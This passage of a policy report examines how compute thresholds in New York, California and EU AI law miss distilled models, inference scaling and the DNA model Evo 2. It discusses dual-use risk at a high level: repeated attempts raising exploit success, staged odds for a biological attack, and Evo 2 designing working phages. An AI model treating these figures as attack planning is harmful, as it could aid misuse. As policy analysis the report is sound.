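The remaining option is to test a model's abilities directly. The EU's power to designate a model below its threshold is one version of this, and the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write another, based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk and updated as the technology changes. Heim and Koessler's objection that nobody can test a model before it exists still applies. When CAISI published its results for V4-Pro on 1 May 2026, the weights were already free to download.

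## New York's deleted clause on distilled models

A developer can also keep its training compute low by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act treated some distilled models as frontier models, even if their own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations, but the March 2026 amendment removed that clause. California and Illinois don't have one either.

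### How a small model learns from a large one

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) called the stronger model the "teacher" and the weaker one the "student". The original method uses the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Ordinary training text shows the student only the word that the writer chose, but the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been reasonable. The developer adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

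loss = −Σ p_teacher(w) × ln p_student(w)

The sum runs over every possible next word w, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Companies that sell access to a model rarely show customers all of these probabilities, so outsiders work from the text instead. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the term now covers this method too. A developer typically takes these steps:

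1. It sends the teacher many prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as debugging code.
2. It saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if that is visible.
3. It throws out the poor answers.
4. It trains the student on the rest.

The teacher can also act as a judge that scores the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

Distillation saves compute mainly because the student's developer doesn't have to repeat the teacher's search for good answers. For its R1 release, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. The trained model solved 73% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 80% for R1, which is about 20 times larger. When DeepSeek gave the same Alibaba model reinforcement learning without R1's examples, it solved only 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens,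 one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 operations, or roughly a thousand dollars' worth of chip time. Alibaba's original training run took thousands of times as many operations, but still fewer than 10^25.

The state laws count a teacher model's training compute only toward the teacher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that reusing an existing model as a teacher can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, though the experiments behind this figure had other purposes.

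### What the legislature passed in June 2025

When Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the bill, *NY State has a new frontier model bill*, a supporter's post on LessWrong, called its coverage of distilled models the biggest difference from earlier bills modelled on SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

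The bill measured compute cost by the market price of the computing power used in the final training run. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The clause's threshold for distilled models was therefore nearly 30 times lower than the threshold for other models.

In the version of the bill that passed, the $5 million threshold applied to the distilled model. An earlier print applied it to the developer's spending, and some summaries, including the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describe it that way.

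The clause would have reached fewer companies than its wording suggests, because the bill's duties applied only to large developers, which had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling a frontier model would have had no duties under the bill, even though the result was itself a frontier model. The definition of distillation was also narrow, requiring a "supervised learning technique" and a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This probably excluded smaller models trained only on a larger model's scores. A model distilled from another distilled model didn't count. A cheap fine-tune like DeepSeek's version of the Alibaba model didn't count either, if "final training run" meant the fine-tuning alone.

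The clause would mostly have affected large companies that shrink their own flagship models into cheaper products. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that frontier developers do this routinely. Under the June text, these companies would have needed a safety protocol and safeguards for the smaller model too. A foreign developer would also have been covered if it had spent enough and its models were available in New York.

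Two other provisions put duties on the developer of the model being distilled. A large developer had to describe how it would test whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. It also had to report unauthorised use of a frontier model within 72 hours if the incident was demonstrable evidence of increased risk, so a company that caught thousands of fake accounts harvesting its model's answers might have had to tell the state. The amended law's list of reportable incidents doesn't include such harvesting.

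### Why the clause was dropped

Bores argued for the clause by presenting distillation as a way for Chinese developers to get around American limits on chip exports, according to Spoken Goods' *Meet the politician the AI industry is trying to stop*, a summary of his interview on the podcast Odd Lots. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gives a similar reason for the bill's $100 million spending test, which would have covered Chinese companies with little revenue.

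The AI Alliance, an association of open-source developers, opposed the whole bill. In a letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) warned that companies might stop releasing open models because of "obligations that apply because they build AI derived from frontier models", and that start-ups would then lose the tools they depend on. It also called the compute threshold a bad proxy for risk, since smaller models already competed with the largest ones. The strength of smaller models is at least as good an argument for covering distilled models as for exempting them.

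The clause's vagueness was a more serious problem. The bill gave no test for "similar or equivalent capabilities", and a developer could train on another model's answers without meaning to, because the web contains a lot of text written by chatbots. The spending tests protected small firms from this uncertainty, but not large ones.

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second one, known as a chapter amendment, to change it. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the June text unless legislators replaced it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy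 Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that she praised the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Technology lobbyists had argued for uniform state laws, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards less "patchwork policy".

These arguments for uniformity would have applied to any departure from California's wording, so they don't show that distilled models are safe to leave out.

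The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new oversight office. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the June text, and its new definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause or cost test. A large developer can now release a distilled model without a transparency report if the model's own training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

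### What the European Union counts

The EU has no separate category for distilled models, but it counts some of the compute used to make them, because recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply this. They don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

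| Counts towards the 10^25 threshold | Doesn't have to count |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Generating samples that the developer then discards | Failed experiments in generating data, if the developer discards the results |
| Fine-tuning and other training that changes the model's weights | Training the parent model used in distillation |

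Suppose a European company trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 operations

This is below the threshold. One trillion of those tokens came from the company's own teacher model, which uses a trillion parameters on each token. The teacher wrote four trillion tokens, and the company kept the best quarter. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, so the teacher's work adds:

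2 × (1 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 operations

The total is 1.4 × 10^25, so the law presumes that the student is a systemic-risk model. Without the discarded samples, it would be 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission allows developers' estimates to be off by 30%, but even if this one is 30% too high, the true total is still above 10^25. If the company published the synthetic data, it could leave out all the compute the teacher used to generate it, which would bring the total below the threshold.

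If both models used ten times as many operations, the student's own training would take 6 × 10^25 and generating the teacher's text would take 8 × 10^25. The European method would add these to get 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold too, but the state laws would count only the student's own training.

The European rule works best when one company owns both models. A developer that gets its data from a rival's chatbot usually doesn't know how many parameters the rival's model has, so it can only guess how much compute the answers took.

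### Proving that one model came from another

New York's clause and the European rule are both difficult to enforce against a developer that hides its use of a rival's model. American companies made many accusations of such use in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million more (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, and one of these campaigns involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot that month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses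 top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

American officials accept much of this. In April the White House said it had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). In September US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. But these disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI overall, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

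Account records can show that someone harvested Claude's answers, and perhaps who did, but not which model the answers trained or how much it improved. To establish that, an investigator needs the student model's training data, which its developer holds, often abroad. Some of the data may have come through intermediaries, since ClawBeat reports that laboratories also bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. New York's clause would also have required the attorney general to show that the teacher model cost more than $100 million in compute, a figure its developer may never have published.

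Defenders of the accused companies say distillation is normal. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's research institute, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Elon Musk said much the same in court about American companies. He acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", the Institute for Law & AI reports. But ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

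Even with perfect records, the European method would add little to the compute count for campaigns of this size. If each of the 16 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens and the teacher used a trillion parameters per token, generating the answers would have taken about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the European threshold. The 151 million exchanges would come to 6% of the threshold, or 30% if they averaged 10,000 tokens. A developer that picks its prompts well can gain a lot from a small amount of the teacher's compute.

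The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, now before Congress, targets distillers. It would require assessments of extraction campaigns and a public list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the aim but warns that the bill could discourage legitimate research. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* urges similar caution about policies that target such a common method. The bill would protect American companies' investments, but its sanctions wouldn't require anyone to test a distilled model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is a safety concern, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

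A regulator could cover models based on performance, without needing to know whose answers they had learned from. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have covered models trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect them to match a 10^26-operation model of 2024 on common benchmarks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* instead suggests allowing for the tenfold saving when counting a reused model's compute. Even if DeepSeek-V3.2 were treated as a distilled model, that adjustment would raise its count only to 4.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half the state threshold.

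## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: ability that training compute does not measure

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at coding, search and many other useful tasks, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier whole-numbered releases had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that if GPT-5 had followed that trend, it would have used 10^27 operations for pre-training alone.

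Like DeepSeek's models, GPT-5 got more ability from each training operation. It also does a lot of computation while answering, and none of the four laws counts that computation.

### Where the two models fall against 10^26

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute conflict. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations, inferred from benchmark scores. The method's average error, a factor of 2.2, gives a range of 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. But tmychow says in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, which would be about 2.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI later guessed that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, which also suggests a total above 10^26. Benchmark-based estimates are too low for models that gain little ability from their compute, so the higher figures are more believable.

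Nobody has published a figure for GPT-5's training compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 operations. If GPT-5 used a similar amount, it falls below the American threshold and above the European one.

The state laws would then treat the weaker model more strictly. If they had been in force in 2025, OpenAI would have had to publish a transparency report for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5. It would still have been a large frontier developer, because it had trained GPT-4.5 and had enough revenue, but its safety framework would have had to cover only its frontier models. The EU would presume both to be systemic-risk models.

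Outsiders know even less about the training compute of the 2026 flagships. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its capability index, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, up from 150 for GPT-5, but gives no compute figures for them. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5, yet in September 2026 it still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that each of five leading developers uses, but not how much went into any one model. The flagships probably took more than 10^26 operations, since training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

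### Which sources of ability the laws count

A model's ability comes partly from pre-training and partly from what the developer does next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Developers use this method to make reasoning models such as R1. After release, users can add inference compute by letting the model reason longer or make more attempts. They can also put the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop that lets it keep working.

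| Source of ability | When the compute is spent | Counted by the three states? | Counted by the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Before release | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by the developer | Before release or before an update | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data written by another model | Before training | Not mentioned | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Inference compute | Every time someone uses the model | No | No |
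| Scaffold | Every time someone uses the model | No | No |

Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning doesn't help much if a small amount of it has a large effect. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million. At about $100 million for 10^26 operations, the price inferred earlier from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the old approach takes 2 × 10^26 operations and the new one 2.2 × 10^25, so only the old one produces a frontier model under the state laws.

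This effect may fade, because developers have been scaling up reinforcement learning much faster than pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate of tenfold growth every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. xAI reportedly reached that level with Grok 4. Once reinforcement learning uses that much compute, it will show up clearly in the training compute that the laws count.

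Most of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate the model's attempts, which is inference. This inference counts as training compute when it happens during training, but the same computation on the same chips does not count when it is done for a paying customer.

### A worked example: 20 attempts at one task

Suppose a model can write a working exploit for a certain software flaw in one attempt out of ten. Someone who runs it once will probably fail. Someone who runs it 20 times gets at least one working exploit with a probability of:

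1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

With 44 attempts the probability is 99%. The model's legal status does not change, because repeated attempts involve no training, and the user pays 20 or 44 times the cost of a single attempt.

Adding inference to the legal count wouldn't change this. If an attempt uses a million tokens on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, it takes about 2 × 10^17 operations. Twenty attempts would take 4 × 10^18, or one 25-millionth of the state threshold.

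The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same one-in-ten chance of success whatever happened before, which is often untrue. A model that solves a tenth of a set of tasks may solve the same tenth every time and never the rest, because it lacks knowledge they require. It would then still solve only a tenth after 20 attempts at each task. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, which is one reason extra attempts eventually stop helping.

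The user must also be able to recognise the right answer. An exploit is easy to check, because the user can run it against a copy of the software. Someone with 20 candidate recipes for a pathogen, two of them correct, would have to test them in a laboratory, which takes skill, materials and months. Repeated attempts should therefore help attackers more with hacking than with biological weapons.

### Measured gains from the same weights

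OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and reported its scores on the American mathematics competition that DeepSeek later used to test R1. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question. o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000. Using a thousand times as much compute to answer each question removed about three-quarters of the errors.

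The returns on extra compute when running a model can be worse. In December 2024 the ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model scored 76% with six attempts per puzzle and 88% with 1,024 attempts, which used 172 times as much compute.

Scaffolds can matter as much as extra attempts. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested three models on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The best of 32 attempts had earned GPT-5 38% of the available points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 32% and Grok 4 21%. Huang and Yang then wrote a program that made the model draft a proof, improve it, check it as a strict grader would, and repair the errors, repeating the process until the proof passed. Each model solved five of the six problems this way. Six problems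 are a small sample, and the program also used a lot of compute. But the baseline already included 32 attempts, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain.

The best evidence on a dangerous skill comes from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), in which the UK's AI Security Institute had seven models attack simulated networks and varied the number of tokens each could use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. Using a newer model helped more. On a network that took 32 steps to break through completely, with a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8.

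The largest known gain comes from the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used its neural network to guide a search through possible moves. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the final network was rated 5,185 with that search and 3,055 without it. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version that searches. Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won.

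Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. The difference comes from both reinforcement learning, which the laws count as training compute, and longer answers, which are not counted.

### Toby Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the most developed argument that inference weakens compute thresholds. His October 2025 report revises his earlier *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Ord argues that regulators could use training compute as a stand-in for ability because for years developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training. If developers and users now improve models by using more compute to run them, a model trained below the threshold can perform like one trained above it. His example is a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses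 10,000 times more inference compute and so performs like one trained with 10^27.

The example depends on how well inference substitutes for training. Ord relies on work for Epoch AI from 2023, which found that ten times more inference was worth about three to ten times more pre-training. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold steps, so the extremes are:

10^24 × 3^4 ≈ 8 × 10^25

10^24 × 10^4 = 10^28

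At the low end, the model still falls short of the American threshold, and at the high end it exceeds that threshold a hundredfold. Performance often levelled off after inference had grown by a few orders of magnitude, so in many tasks the fourth step may not be available. Ord accepts this, but notes that companies keep increasing the amount of inference a model can use before its performance levels off. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. He thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, may already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations.

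Users can also concentrate inference compute on a few hard problems. A developer who makes pre-training ten times larger pays ten times more for every later task, but a user can spend 1,000 times more on one problem and nothing extra on the rest. Someone who wants a single exploit can therefore reach a level of ability that would be far too expensive for everyday use. The Center for Data Innovation makes a related objection to compute thresholds, that equally capable models may face different rules because reasoning models incur much of their cost with each query.

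Like the DeepSeek results, Ord's argument mainly undermines the assumption that models below a compute threshold are safe to ignore. He doesn't conclude that regulators should drop the thresholds. Models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

### Whether cloud providers could watch the heavy users

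Expensive inference may also make dangerous use rarer and easier to see. Ord himself makes part of this argument. If a developer improves a model by using 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, so the new ability spreads slowly. The first systems to match human experts may cost more than the experts, which would give governments time to study the systems. Stolen or openly published weights would be worth less, because whoever obtained them would still have to pay for the chips to run them.

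Chips are also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If dangerous work needs a lot of inference, the law could require a few companies to know their customers and report suspicious ones, much as banks do. Such a rule would work whichever model the customer ran and however little compute was used to train it.

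This reply holds for anyone who wants to run a capable model at scale, such as a criminal group attacking thousands of companies at once, but it is weak for someone with one target. Ten thousand attempts of the size used above come to 2 × 10^21 operations. A rented server with eight H100 chips would need about a week to perform them at the efficiency of a training run, and perhaps a month at the lower efficiency typical of inference. A provider looking for unusually large customers would not notice one server. Ord makes the same exception for people who need only a few answers, such as information on getting chemical or biological weapons, and says inference scaling increases the number of models that could help them.

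Monitoring also depends on what the provider can see. A company that serves its own model can read the prompts and notice that somebody has asked for the same exploit 500 times, but a cloud company that rents out a server usually sees only that the chips are in use. Ord expects inference to make monitoring harder overall, because it doesn't need a huge data centre and many smaller suppliers can provide it. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a lot of inference could run on chips that no major AI developer controls.

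### What other triggers would cost to apply

Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 operations of pre-training, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. Developers know both facts about their own models, so the rule would be easy to check. But nearly every strong model is now a reasoning model, so the second threshold would become the main one, with the same drawbacks as lowering the state threshold to 10^24 for everyone. Ord concedes that a second threshold would make the rule less clear.

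A law could instead cover whoever controls a large amount of inference capacity. That is harder to measure than training compute, because a chip's operations per second are a poor guide to how fast it can run a model. The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists among its November 2026 reports, also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A threshold set in operations per second would have allowed about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start. A capacity test would also cover cloud companies and popular chatbots but miss anyone running a model on a single server.

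A spending threshold would deal with the developer's side of the problem. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with what they spent on the final training of released models:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
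| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A test based on total spending would treat GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 alike, since OpenAI's spending rose even though the compute in its final training runs probably fell. Applying the test would require accounts that few companies publish. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed theirs only because they were listing their shares in Hong Kong. The test would also not account for a user who buys more attempts.

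Testing a model's abilities with a generous inference budget would come closest to measuring the danger. The EU's code of practice already asks developers of systemic-risk models to take inference into account, and the EU could use test results to extend its rules to a model below its training-compute threshold. According to Ord, California couldn't do so under SB 53 as it stands.

The inference is affordable. A test with 200 tasks, 100 attempts at each and a price of $5 per attempt would cost $100,000, about 2% of what DeepSeek reported for V3's final run and a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's budget. Choosing the scaffold is harder, since a tester using only the best-of-32 method would have badly underrated GPT-5 at olympiad mathematics. A tester can also miss an ability by making too few attempts. If a model succeeds one time in ten, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time,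 and 20 attempts will all fail 12% of the time. To find an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts, the tester has to pay for thousands of them, as a determined attacker would.

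## Evo 2: a biology model that fails every test at once

Evo 2 works with DNA, whereas the GPT and DeepSeek models work mainly with human language and computer code. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, built it with the chip company Nvidia and scientists at several universities, and released it in February 2025. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, usually written A, C, G and T. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter in a sequence, much as a chatbot model learns by predicting the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) report in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained it on 9 trillion letters from all domains of life, and that it can predict the effects of mutations without training for that task specifically. It can also write new sequences as long as a small genome.

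Arc published the model's weights, code and training data. But its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an update written a year after the release, gives safety as the reason. It reports that the omission made the model worse at predicting human viruses, and that the model's attempts to generate proteins from dangerous viruses were "effectively random". No law required Arc to leave anything out or to run these tests.

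### Evo 2 under the state laws

It is unclear whether Evo 2 is a foundation model under the state laws. Its training data is broad by the standards of biology, and researchers have adapted the model to study Alzheimer's risk, livestock breeding and how DNA folds inside a cell. But its output is always DNA, so a developer could argue that Evo 2 isn't "designed for generality of output". The laws don't specify whether generality within one science is enough.

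The compute threshold settles the matter anyway. Evo 2 treats each letter of DNA as a token, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

The states' threshold is about 46 times higher.

Arc would also fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. It relies mainly on donations, and its yearly income is almost certainly far lower than that. Nvidia's revenue is far above the threshold, but it would count only if one organisation controlled the other, and a research partnership isn't control. Nvidia's model page, *arc / evo2-40b*, states that Nvidia neither owns nor developed the model, although Arc credits Nvidia's scientists as partners.

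New York's academic exemption wouldn't help Arc if the state lowered its thresholds. The text from the New York State Senate exempts academic research only at accredited colleges and universities in New York, plus Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. Arc isn't a university, and its partner universities are in California and Washington. With lower thresholds, New York's law would apply to Stanford if it trained a copy of Evo 2, but not to Columbia. An earlier version of the bill from the New York State Senate exempted academic research at accredited institutions without limiting it to New York. California has no exemption for academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

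Nobody therefore has to account to these states for Evo 2's biological risks before harm occurs. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the model to help make a weapon. If a large frontier developer's chatbot used Evo 2 as a tool, that developer would have to consider its own model's part in any catastrophic risk. However, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to that harm.

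### Whether DNA is a language in EU law

The AI Act's text could more easily cover a model like Evo 2. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. A recital adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data without human labels, should count. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters.

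The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, suggest that Evo 2 is not a general-purpose model. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 used about 20 times that much compute but generates only DNA. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples that fall outside the definition.

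Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examined the same question for ESM3, a model that designs proteins, and concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, suggests two ways to change this. The Commission could declare that protein and DNA sequences are languages, or use a clause in its guidelines that admits other models of exceptional generality. The first looks strained, since the Commission chose language because it is useful for communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning on almost any subject. The second fits Evo 2 better, though the Commission would have to accept that many tasks within genetics count as a wide range.

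Either change would achieve little by itself. Evo 2 was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so Arc would have to complete only the basic paperwork required for an open model like DeepSeek-V3. Arc would have to assess biological risks only if the Commission also designated the model as posing a systemic risk. The Act's designation criteria mention biological sequences, so legislators evidently had such models in mind. But the Commission can't apply those criteria to a model that isn't general-purpose.

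### The threshold of 10^23 operations

The United States once had a rule for models like Evo 2. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the source of the 10^26 threshold, set a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Developers of models above either threshold had to report to the federal government on their plans, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous abilities.

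The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because biology models are much smaller than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred of them soon after the order and found only one above 10^23, the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B. It took about as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3, released three years earlier. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The table applies the order's biological threshold to five models.

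| Model | Main training data | Estimated compute | Above 10^23 and mainly biological? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, smallest version | Proteins | About 6 × 10^21 | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Galactica-120B | Mostly text, some biology | Above 10^23 | No, mostly text |

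Sources disagree about how much computation went into training ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.1 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, but Hopkins gives about 10^24 for the largest. The formula supports Hopkins, because the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report come to only 6 × 10^21 operations. The disagreement matters because only the smallest version has open weights.

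The word "primarily" created another gap. A model trained with 10^25 operations is trained on roughly ten trillion tokens. Epoch AI counted about seven billion known protein sequences, or about two trillion tokens at 300 amino acids each. A developer could therefore train a chatbot of that size on every known protein, and those sequences would make up only about a fifth of its data.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a month before Arc released Evo 2. The government had proposed detailed reporting requirements for frontier models but never finalized them, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. No rule has replaced the biological threshold. The three states copied the order's 10^26 threshold but left out the biological one.

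A White House order of June 2026 lets developers give the government early access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, note that the scheme is voluntary and concerns cybersecurity. According to Crowell & Moring, the order also sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models.

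### How dangerous such models are

Researchers disagree about the danger. Hopkins argues that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could attempt a biological attack, whereas biology models could make the worst attack worse. The review by Qureshi and colleagues cites Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and other researchers who consider it highly likely that AI tools will help people make biological weapons.

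Part of this dispute is about how to count partial help. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 might make four of them easier, though they call these judgments subjective. Peppin and colleagues hold that a tool matters only if it changes the outcome by itself. But small gains multiply. Suppose an attacker has an even chance at each step and a model raises four of the chances to 60%:

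without the model: 0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

with the model: 0.6^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 1.6%

The attacker's chance of success doubles, although no single step changed much. The example assumes the steps are independent and the attacker is already fairly competent at all of them. Someone who can't do the laboratory work at all has almost no chance of success, with or without software.

The strongest evidence of what Evo 2 can do comes from its designs for bacteriophages, harmless viruses that infect only bacteria. Arc trained the model further on thousands of bacteriophage genomes and had it design new ones. Of the 285 designs Arc tested, 16 produced working viruses. Although these viruses have just 11 genes, the result shows that a genome model can write a complete working virus, with help from specialised data and a laboratory. Arc hopes that such designs will one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

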